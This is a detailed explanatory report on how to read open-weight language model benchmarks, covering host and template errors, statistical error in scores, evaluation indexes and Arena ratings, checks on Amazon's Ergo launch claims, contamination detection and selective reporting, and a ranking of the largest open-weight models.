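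vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces some causes. vLLM is free software for running models, and an engineer who used it to run Kimi K2 at first got 218 valid tool calls, against 1,286 from Moonshot's service. The largest fault was in the template that turns a conversation into text for the model. vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation in plain text when it should have called a tool. The software also garbled empty messages and rejected some calls over the format of their labels. After repairs the number of valid calls rose to 1,007. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the user had not offered, which Moonshot's service prevents with an extra program that restricts what the model can write. Some of the quality that users see at Moonshot therefore comes from software that isn't in the downloaded files.

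Moonshot later expanded the tool into the Kimi Vendor Verifier. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many odd benchmark results came from wrong sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. The verifier first checks that a host enforces the right settings. It then tests image reading, tool calls, coding and long mathematics problems. The long problems can expose memory faults and damage from low precision that short questions miss. Moonshot publishes reference scores, including 98.4% on the AIME 2025 mathematics test. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics cards each.

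The developer's own service is usually the most reliable reference, but testers with private tasks may not want to share them with the developer. These testers can use another host if they first check that it reproduces a known public score, and they should name the host and the test date in the results.

### Repeating the runs and estimating the error

Even with all of this fixed, a score is only an estimate. If a model attempts each of n independent tasks once and passes a share p of them, the standard error of its pass rate is √(p(1−p)/n). This is roughly how far the pass rate typically falls from the one the model would reach on an unlimited supply of similar tasks.

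Suppose two models score 77.9% and 74.2% on 100 tasks. The first score has a standard error of √(0.779 × 0.221 ÷ 100), or 4.1 points, and the second has a standard error of 4.4 points. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(4.1² + 4.4²), or about 6.0 points. The 3.7-point lead is smaller than that, and its 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from 8 points behind to almost 16 ahead. A lead of this size would stand out clearly only with about 1,000 tasks.

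Running both models on the same tasks can reduce the error. An unusually hard set of tasks then lowers both scores, and tasks that both models pass or both fail don't affect the difference. If d is the share of tasks that exactly one model passes and Δ is the difference in scores, the standard error of that difference is √((d − Δ²)/n). If the models' results were unrelated, they would disagree on about 36% of tasks, and the error would again be 6.0 points. If they disagree on only 12%, the error falls to 3.4 points. In the best case, where the weaker model passes no task that the stronger one fails, d is 3.7% and the error is 1.9 points, so the lead is still only about two standard errors. These calculations require results for each task, which developers' score tables leave out.

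Repeated runs reduce another source of error, the luck of a single attempt. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Setting the temperature to 0, which should make the model choose the most probable token every time, did not remove the variation.

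However, more attempts can't make up for too few tasks. If chance differences between attempts at the same task caused half the variance in the first model's score above, five attempts at each task would cut the score's standard error from 4.1 to 3.2 points, and no number of attempts would bring it below 2.9.

Even the best-known tests are often small. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% for its model and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, a gap of less than half a task. When Artificial Analysis ran the test, Kimi came first with 67%. Neither result is good evidence that either model is better at terminal work.

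### Reporting score, cost and time

Buyers need to know what a model costs to run as well as how it scores. At maximum effort, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 on the Intelligence Index for $1.27 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 for $10.04. Someone with thousands of routine jobs would probably choose Sol despite its lower score.

Since June 2026, Artificial Analysis has reported cost, time and output tokens per task, as well as prices per token. It says it calculates time by dividing the number of output tokens by the speed of the developer's service or, if that is unavailable, by the median speed across hosts. This probably leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for its tools. For an open-weight model, the figure also reflects a typical hosted copy, and the same model may run much slower on the user's own machine. Token counts are worth recording separately because they stay valid when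 a host changes its prices or buys faster hardware.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Few users can run such tests themselves, so most rely on published indexes. Developers and journalists comparing open-weight models most often quote the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Version 5, from 27 October 2026, is a weighted average of nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score.

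| Test | Weight | Tasks × attempts | What the model does | Private tasks or answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 × 1 | Completes parts of long business projects | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 × 1 | Operates simulated office software | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 × 5 | Answers questions about long documents | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 × 3 | Changes code in real projects | Yes |
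| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 × 3 | Completes tasks in a terminal | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 × 3 | Carries out research tasks in a terminal | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 × 5 | Solves research-level physics problems | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | 3,000 × 1 | Recalls facts, or admits it doesn't know | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 × 1 | Answers expert questions | No |

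Most of these give a percentage, but AA-Briefcase gives a rating based on comparisons between models' work. Artificial Analysis converts this rating to a fraction with the formula (rating − 500) ÷ 2,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 becomes 0.656, which adds 9.8 points to the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index.

Artificial Analysis often changes its tests. It replaced the models that grade answers in August 2026, which raised scores slightly, then changed several tests in September and again in October. The October change sharply lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. On 23 October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported a score of 55, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later, with both models unchanged, version 5 gave Opus 58 again and Kimi 46. Kimi was furthest behind the leaders on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, both of which are public, so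 the move to private tests can't be the whole explanation. The new version gives more weight to things that Kimi does less well.

Scores from different versions therefore can't go in one ranking. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 46.2 in a September listing, which looks level with Kimi's 46 but comes from an easier set of tests. Older models often have no new score. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka describes a gallery of 110 models, only 15 of which had a version 5 total by 2 November.

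The index does not adjust for size. Willison noted that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 in August, one point below a GLM model with 753 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion. That was a remarkable result for Qwen, but it may also mean that the tests used then gave little credit for what the larger models' extra weights store. Artificial Analysis publishes charts that plot the index against total or active parameters, which show the best score at each size. Version 5 of the index suits large models better than small ones, because several of its tests are so hard that small models pass only a handful of tasks. Two small models a point apart on it are probably too close to rank.

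### Scales that link different tests

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can put models on one scale even if they took different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is then

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The test's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% and one with 140 should score 25%. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the same two models should score 59% and 39%.

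A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from whatever scores exist. If model A took tests 1 and 2 and model B took tests 2 and 3, test 2 links them, and other models' results show how hard tests 1 and 3 are. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the current estimate covers 59 tests and 264 models. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. It also publishes a 90% interval for each model.

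The ECI has some drawbacks for comparing models of different sizes. Epoch AI combines its own runs with outside leaderboards and developers' reports, so the harness and effort behind the scores vary. It acknowledges that a specialised model can score low despite being very good in its field, and small models are often specialised. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to appear, which many small models won't have on recent tests. A member of Epoch AI says in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that coverage of smaller models is "spottier" because the group gives priority to the most capable ones.

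A single number is also a simplification. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* scores four skills separately instead. This matters when comparing models of different sizes, because Li's work on obscure facts suggests that a small model may reason as well as a large one but know much less. Its ECI would then depend on whether most of its available scores come from mathematics or knowledge tests.

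Artificial Analysis launched its own scale of this kind, the Progress Index, along with version 5. It draws on the company's own tests, so conditions are more uniform than in the ECI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses it instead of the Intelligence Index to compare models across several years. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, Kimi K3.1 Pro 337 and Amazon's Ergo 323. The published charts show each model at its highest-scoring effort setting, so they compare each model's best performance regardless of cost.

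### Arena ratings

On Arena, formerly LMArena, a user enters a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the answer they prefer. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that model A beats model B is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), where A and B are their ratings, so a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. Votes have sampling error too. If two evenly matched models are compared 1,000 times, the standard error of the win rate is 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 rating points.

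Arena works better than a very hard test for comparing small models, because a voter can prefer one of two flawed answers where a strict test would fail both. It is less reliable for measuring how far a small model trails a large one, because both may answer an easy request well, and the vote then depends on taste. Kimi K3 entered Arena's ranking of website code in first place, with a rating of 1,679, but that shows only that people liked its pages. Voters have little chance to check whether the code is secure or easy to maintain, and the rating doesn't account for the cost of each answer or how much memory the model needed.

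## How to check a developer's claim to have the best model

On 1 December 2026, Amazon announced that Ergo "ranks first among U.S. open-weights models" on all seven coding benchmarks it reports. Amazon's published scores support this claim, but not a broader one that included Chinese models or tests other than coding. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, beats Ergo on three of the seven coding benchmarks. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work that Amazon lists further down, Ergo scores 86.2, behind two American models, Inkling 2 Small (88.4) and Muse Spark Open (86.3).

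Inkling 2 Small, from the startup Thinking Machines Lab, is Ergo's closest American rival on all seven coding tests, three of which are Amazon's own. An asterisk in the table marks a score Amazon took from an independently run leaderboard.

| Test | Owner | Ergo | Inkling 2 Small | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE | Amazon | 65.4 | 51.3 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | Amazon | 20.5 | 6.0 | 13.1 | 60.1 |
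| Code Quality | Amazon | 32.1 | 26.6 | 28.1 | 49.6 |
| DeepSWE | Public | 74.2 | 67.3 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Public | 31.5 | 25.9* | 29.3 | 62.3* |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Public | 46.2 | 12.9 | 63.3 | 65.2* |
| ProgramBench | Public | 23.5 | 12.2 | 24.1 | 68.8 |

### Who ran the tests

Amazon compared thirteen models on seven coding tests, for a total of 91 scores. It produced 83 of those scores itself, including 34 of the 35 for the five American open-weight models.

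Tables that mix sources can mislead. Marie's *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026) shows this with four launches from a single week. On AutomationBench, a test of office software, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. A gap that wide almost certainly comes from differences in the test version, harness or scoring. Marie accepts quoting a published score if the conditions match, but a developer may try many configurations of its own model and compare the best one with an older or lower-effort result for a rival.

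A developer that runs every model itself can still favour its own, even without meaning to, because it knows which tools and instructions suit that model. Amazon Science's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* argues that the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools and instructions, increasingly limits what agents can do. It reports state-of-the-art results from reducing the mismatch between what a model intends and what the harness executes.

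One way to check the claim is to compare the developer's scores for rival models with the scores the rivals published. OpenAI reported 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, while Amazon measured 71.2%. Using OpenAI's figure reduces Ergo's lead over Astra from 3.0 points to 0.1.

Amazon measured 63.3% for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 65.7% from Moonshot AI and 67% from Artificial Analysis. The test is so small that Amazon's and Moonshot's figures are less than two tasks apart. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Amazon's score for Kimi is again 2.4 points below Moonshot's, at 35.7 against 38.1. The two companies' scores for GPT-6 Astra are within 0.2 points of each other on both tests, so Kimi may have run in slightly worse conditions at Amazon, but the gaps in its scores are small enough that they could also be chance. Moonshot's table also mixes its own runs with outside scores,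 as Franzen warned in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). Whichever of the three Terminal-Bench 4.0 figures is used, Kimi leads Ergo by at least 17 points on that test.

Amazon's table also includes two non-coding tests that Artificial Analysis ran on every model. Ergo comes first among the American open-weight models on both. It scored 70.0% on AutomationBench-AA, where Muse Spark Open was next with 49.7%, and 1,615 on AA-Briefcase, where Inkling 2 Small was next with 1,527. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored between 0 and 4.1 on all seven coding tests. Amazon's setup is probably not to blame, because Artificial Analysis also got only 3.0% from it on AutomationBench-AA.

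### Missing rivals and unequal sizes

A model can rank first in a developer's table because the table leaves out its strongest competitor. Amazon's table includes Inkling 2 Small, which seems to have been the most important American rival, since *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the previous top US open model. The table leaves out Nemotron 4 Super, but Amazon could hardly have tested it in time because NVIDIA announced it on the same day as Ergo.

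The omissions matter more for Amazon's second claim, that Ergo is first or second among all the open-weight models it compares. The table has no model from DeepSeek, Alibaba or MiniMax. EconoTimes' *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that three days after Ergo's release, it ranked fourth among open models in Agent Arena. That index is based on how models perform in users' own agent sessions. Kimi is the only open-weight model that beats Ergo on any of Amazon's seven coding tests. At least two of the three models ahead of Ergo in Agent Arena were therefore either missing from Amazon's table or did not beat Ergo on any of those tests.

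Agent Arena also supports Amazon's claim to lead the American models, but Ergo's score of 1,108 is close to a tie with Inkling 2 Small's 1,104. Amazon's scores are percentages, so the margins aren't directly comparable, but Ergo's 33-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is much clearer.

Amazon's claim also doesn't account for model size. The next table adds size for the open-weight models with known parameter counts. Beam's counts come from its full name as listed on SvelteBench, a web programming test.

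| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | DeepSWE | AI SWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8T | 104B | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | 1.1T | 55B | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816B | 42B | 56.6 | 28.1 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594B | 17B | 67.3 | 51.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550B | 55B | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Beam | 501B | 23B | 42.0 | 26.4 |

Ergo has almost twice as many total parameters as Inkling 2 Small and more than three times as many active ones. Both are on the size frontier for these six models, by total and by active parameters, so neither is simply the better model for its size. At 4 bits, Inkling's weights would take about 297 GB and Ergo's at least 550 GB, so someone with 400 GB of memory would do better with Inkling, even though Ergo wins every coding test. Two other American models are off the frontier by both measures. Muse Spark Open is larger than Inkling in total and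 active parameters and scores lower on all seven tests, and the same is true of Nemotron 3 Ultra compared with Beam.

### Whether the order survives on held-out tasks

A held-out test uses tasks that its owner keeps private so developers can't train models on them. Amazon drew the tasks for its three held-out tests from businesses ranging from retail to chip design, and considers these tests the most objective measure of how Ergo will perform for customers. Ergo stays first among the American open-weight models on all three, but its position relative to the strongest rivals is less stable.

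On DeepSWE, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 77.9, Ergo 74.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 71.3. On AI SWE the order is reversed, with Opus at 85.3, Ergo at 65.4 and Kimi at 58.6. DeepSWE may no longer separate strong models well, since eight of the thirteen models score between 67 and 78 on it, while the same eight range from 44 to 85 on AI SWE. That would make the gaps smaller, but it shouldn't by itself reverse the order.

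Perhaps Moonshot trained Kimi on tasks similar to DeepSWE's. It could have done this without the test's own questions, because a developer can produce thousands of problems in the same format and reward the model when its code passes automatic checks. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, from a company that builds such tasks, recommends ProgramBench's format for training because its many checks reward partial progress. Kimi's scores on two other tests give this explanation some support. Franzen reports that Artificial Analysis measured 13% for Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 67% for K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks, the same upgrade raised the score only from 55.95% to 61.2%. The tests differ in difficulty and the larger gain may be real, but a general improvement in coding would normally show more clearly on the internal test too.

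Special training is less convincing as a full explanation of Kimi's drop because two older closed models also score lower on AI SWE than on DeepSWE. Claude Opus 4.8 drops 19.3 points, exactly as much as Kimi, and GPT-5.5 drops 13.9 points. If special training explains Kimi's drop, something similar would have to explain theirs.

The two tests may also differ in the skills they measure. Work inside Amazon probably depends on tools and conventions that are rare in public code, so a model that learns quickly from the files it is given would have an advantage. In that case both rankings could be right, and buyers should trust whichever test is closer to their own work.

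AI SWE may also favour Amazon, which chose the tasks, the harness and the grading. Even with the test data kept out of training, Ergo would benefit if Amazon had trained it on other internal code or had chosen between versions by their scores on these tests. Familiarity with a company's habits can help a lot, as Ding found in *What the Specification Did Not Say* (2026). Coding benchmarks often take their automatic checks from the original project, and these may require a name or file path that the task description never mentions. This was true of 25 of the 98 tasks in the SWE-Milestone benchmark. The affected parts failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without the problem. Removing the affected checks didn't upset the ranking of models, but the checks did favour agents that reproduced the original project's names. If AI SWE has the same problem, a model that knows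 Amazon's naming habits would do better on it. Any such advantage is limited, though, because Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 beat Ergo by 13 to 20 points on AI SWE.

Two experiments would help separate these explanations. An outside tester could run Ergo and Kimi on private code from several other companies. If Kimi won, that would suggest AI SWE favors Ergo. If Ergo won, the tester could rewrite the DeepSWE problems to need the same skills in a different format, with new instructions and new checks. Kimi would keep its lead on the rewritten problems if it is better at that kind of work, but lose it if the lead came from practice with the format.

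Tests on other companies' code already exist. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes one based on private code that the company licensed from businesses. The company ran eight combinations of model and harness on ten tasks, for 640 runs in total. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%. Ten tasks are too few to establish a 7-point difference between Ergo and Kimi, however many times each model attempts them.

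### Contamination and how to detect it

A test is contaminated for a model if the model's training data contained the questions or answers. Coding tests are especially prone to contamination because many use real bugs from public projects, whose fixes, release notes and discussions are on the web.

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. OpenAI published the test in August 2024 and later stopped using it, for reasons given in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The company became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needed a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning contained the memorized detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1, which matches the project's release notes.

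OpenAI then looked for contamination in GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, correct fix and automatic tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to draw out details of the task from the model being tested, and could change its prompts and strategy after each answer. A judge model graded contamination from none to strong, based on how much new information about the task each answer contained. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports that all three models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. It also points to a possible strategic motive for OpenAI, since a contaminated test can make rivals, especially open-source models, look better.

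A simpler method is to withhold information a task requires and see whether the model still answers correctly. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only a bug's description and asked which file contained the bug. Models named the right file for up to 76% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but for at most 53% of tasks from projects outside the benchmark. Some of that gap may be due to how well known the projects are rather than to the models having seen the test itself.

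Open weights make another check easier, because anyone can calculate the probability that a downloaded model assigns to an exact text. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) compares the probability of a test's questions in their published order with their probability when shuffled. If the published order is clearly more probable, the model has very likely seen the test. None of these methods can measure how many points a model gained from seeing the test, and a model that passes them all may still have seen it.

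Switching to a newer public test may help only for a while. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but the top score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated in July that about 30% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken. If all of those were impossible to pass fairly, a fair score couldn't be much above 70%. But some of them may be too lenient instead, so the 80.3% score doesn't prove contamination.

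### Selective reporting

Developers also choose which results to publish. Amazon's phrase "we report" doesn't show how many other coding tests it ran. For ProgramBench, Amazon gives the share of tasks that each model "almost resolved", although a task counts as fully resolved only when the rebuilt program passes every check. For GDPval-AA, it used version 1.0, while Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists version 2.1. Amazon may have had good reasons for both choices. In its favour, it also published several results on which Ergo does poorly, and it could have picked easier wins, such as SvelteBench, where Kimi K3.1 Pro has 97.8% and Ergo is one of 39 models with a perfect score.

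The best-known dispute over selective reporting involved Meta. On 5 April 2025 it released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1,417 on Arena, enough for second place. Meta had earned that rating with an experimental version tuned for conversation rather than the version people could download, and disclosed this only in small print. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons so that people could judge for themselves. It also added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

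Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem went beyond Meta. The study covered about 2 million Arena comparisons between 243 models. Arena let developers test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result, and Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. This practice can raise the published rating through luck alone. Suppose that all 27 versions were equally good and that each rating had a standard error of 11 points, about what 1,000 votes would give. The highest of the 27 ratings would then be, on average, about 22 points (2.0 standard errors) too high.

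Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models had received a combined 29.7%. To test how much this data helps, they fine-tuned a model with different shares of it. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test based on Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

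Arena disputed much of this, replying that its policy on private testing was public and open to every developer, that new votes after release correct for a lucky start, and that ArenaHard relies on an AI judge instead of human voters. New votes do remove luck, but a developer that tested 27 versions still has the advantage of having chosen the one whose style voters like best, and that advantage may be worth little outside Arena.

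After the Llama 4 episode, Arena revised its policies to make results fair and reproducible. After the study, it said it would change how it selects models for comparison, because closed models had been appearing more often. But it refused to publish ratings for versions that developers never release, arguing that nobody could use those models.

### A checklist for reading a release table

- Read the qualifiers in the claim, such as "US", "open", "coding" and "we report", and see which model would come first without each of them.
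- Find out who ran each score. Compare the developer's figures for its rivals with the rivals' own figures and with an independent tester's.
- List the strong or recent models that are missing.
- Write total and active parameters next to the scores.
- See whether the order is the same on public and held-out tests. Give most weight to private tests that belong to none of the competing developers.
- Confirm that the model tested is the one available for download.
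- Ignore leads of only a task or two.
- Look for an audit of the test itself. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements behind its tests, its checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

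## Which developers lead among the largest models

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model of any size, probably by a wide margin. The next-best models, from Amazon, Thinking Machines Lab and five Chinese developers, are probably within a few points of one another. All of these models have more than 150 billion total parameters, so their weights take up at least 75 GB even at 4 bits per parameter.

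### The ranking

The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a Japanese-language page comparing open-weight models, as of 22 November 2026. They all use version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index. The last four models had no score there, so the table gives an estimate or an upper limit for each.

| Model | Developer | Weights out (2026) | Total | Active | Licence | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
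| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 4 Nov | 2.8T | 104B | Custom | 46 |
| Hy4 | Tencent, China | Preview 28 Aug | 774B | 50B | Apache 2.0 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek, China | By 27 Oct | 552B | 16B | MIT | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | By 4 Sep | 753B | 40B | Custom | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab, US | By 22 Nov | 594B | 17B | Apache 2.0 | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi, China | By 22 Nov | 1T | 42B | Unconfirmed | 30 |
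| Ling 3.1 Flash 1019 | InclusionAI, China | Unconfirmed | 560B | 25B | Unconfirmed | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | Unconfirmed | 1.1T | 52B | Unconfirmed | 26 |
| K2-Horizon | IFM, United Arab Emirates | 4 Sep | 375B | 23B | Apache 2.0 | 18 |
| Beam | Reflection, US | By 22 Nov | 501B | 23B | Unconfirmed | 18 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 1 Dec | 1.1T | 55B | Custom | 31–42 (estimate) |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 15 Oct | 816B | 42B | Custom | 20s (estimate) |
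| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA, US | About June | 550B | 55B | Custom, permissive | Below 18 (estimate) |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | 27 Jul | 2.8T | 104B | Custom | 32 at most |

The licences shown for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4 are those of the preceding releases, Kimi K3 and Tencent's preview of Hy4. K2-Horizon, from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), is neither Chinese nor Western.

The order from second to seventh place means little. Sampling error gives the index a standard error of about 1.3 points for models at this level, even without counting the error in AA-Briefcase. A one-point lead is therefore no evidence that one model is better, and Hy4's three-point lead over GLM-5.3 could be due to chance. Kimi's 11-point lead is far too large to be due to chance.

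DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat Kimi on FrontierCode 2.0, which requires models to make changes to real software projects. Artificial Analysis found that DeepSeek's model scored 28%, the best of any open-weight model, with less than a sixth of Kimi's active parameters. Kimi did much better on Terminal-Bench-Science, scoring 34% to DeepSeek's 13%. That test accounts for about three points of the gap between them on the index.

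Several large Chinese models are missing from the table because they have no comparable score. Alibaba's large Qwen3.8 beat Muse Spark Open on a coding test that Meta reported, but the only Qwen model on the November list has 27 billion parameters. MiniMax's M3 isn't on the list either. Shepparton News, citing Reuters, reported that MiniMax was also developing a 2.7-trillion-parameter model and planned to release it as early as the third quarter of 2026.

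DeepSeek's V4 Pro is also missing. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, and it and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 were China's two largest models until Kimi K3 appeared. In late October, Artificial Analysis said that V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 ranked first among models with released weights, at 32 points each. If Artificial Analysis had rescored V4 Pro by then, DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash had caught up with or passed a model about three times its size. Kimi K3's upper limit in the table is based on the same statement.

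### Estimating the missing scores

Amazon published results for eight open-weight models on four of the index's nine tests, which together make up 45% of the index: AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science. Multiplying a model's result on each test by that test's weight gives the points it earns on these four. Five of the eight models also have a full index score, and subtracting these points from that score gives their points on the other five tests.

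| Model | Points from the four tests | Points from the other five | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 21.9 | 46 |
| Ergo | 19.7 | ? | ? |
| GLM-5.3 | 15.1 | 16.9 | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 12.7 | 13.3 | 26 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 11.7 | 19.3 | 31 |
| Muse Spark Open | 9.0 | ? | ? |
| Beam | 6.6 | 11.4 | 18 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.0 | ? | ? |

The five scored models earn between 11.4 and 21.9 points on the remaining tests. If Ergo does too, its index score will be between 31 and 42. It is very unlikely to match Kimi, because it would need about 26 points from these tests and Kimi gets 22. It would need about 15 to match Hy4, and Kimi, Inkling and GLM-5.3 all get more than that. Ergo is therefore likely to place second, but Agent Arena ranks it fourth among open models, which makes this less certain.

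The same method gives Muse Spark Open a score between 20 and 31. The upper end is too high, because Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) said on 5 November that a score of 31 would be the highest of any open-weight model from outside China. Nemotron 3 Ultra did worse than Beam on all four tests, so its total is probably below Beam's 18.

These are rough estimates. The two Terminal-Bench results come mostly from Amazon. Artificial Analysis reports a higher figure for Kimi on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but using it would change Kimi's subtotal by less than half a point.

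### Which promised weights are available

Moonshot kept its promise to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November. Inkling 2 Small also began as a closed model. On 5 November, Thinking Machines Lab said in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that it would publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. They weren't yet on Hugging Face on 7 November, according to PyTorchKR's *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (2026). By 22 November, DeepInfra, Nebius and Together AI were hosting the model, so the weights were almost certainly public.

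Reflection had not released Beam's weights when Lambert wrote about the model on 17 October. Five outside companies were hosting it by 22 November.

Mistral Large 4 is harder to confirm as open-weight. Amazon and Artificial Analysis both class it that way, but Artificial Analysis also called K3.1 Pro open-weight before its weights were released. On 22 November, Mistral was the only listed host for Large 4. Ling 3.1 Flash and the final version of Hy4 were also available only from their developers. Anyone planning to run one of these three models should first look for its weights.

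GLM-5.3 has been released, but its release date is uncertain. Interconnects lists both GLM-5.3 and K2-Horizon under 4 September, but its directory already showed an adoption score for GLM-5.3 and none for K2-Horizon. The score requires seven days of data, so Z.ai may have published the weights about a week earlier, when the two-week delay it had announced was due to end.

### What the leading developers did

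Moonshot changed the design of the network for Kimi K3, then greatly increased the training that follows for K3.1 Pro. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, the model card, the new design has three main parts:

- Kimi Delta Attention keeps a running summary of the text in a fixed amount of memory, unlike the growing KV cache of ordinary attention.
- Attention Residuals let each layer choose which earlier layers' results to draw on. In a standard network, each layer receives the sum of everything before it.
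- A sparser mixture of experts uses only 3.7% of the weights for each token in K3.1 Pro, compared with 5% in Ergo.

Moonshot says the new architecture gives 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of computation, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. K3 therefore presumably needed about 40% of the computation that Moonshot's earlier design would have needed for the same quality. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which is smaller than the parameter count suggests. That is about 4.5 bits per weight, so Moonshot evidently distributes most of the model at 4-bit precision.

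K3.1 Pro is the same model with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a network that predicts text into one that carries out tasks. Moonshot AI attributes the model's gains to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the choices behind the successful ones more likely. Moonshot trained the model on hundreds of kinds of work together. To do so, it rebuilt the software that runs the practice tasks, schedules the attempts and checks the tasks' quality.

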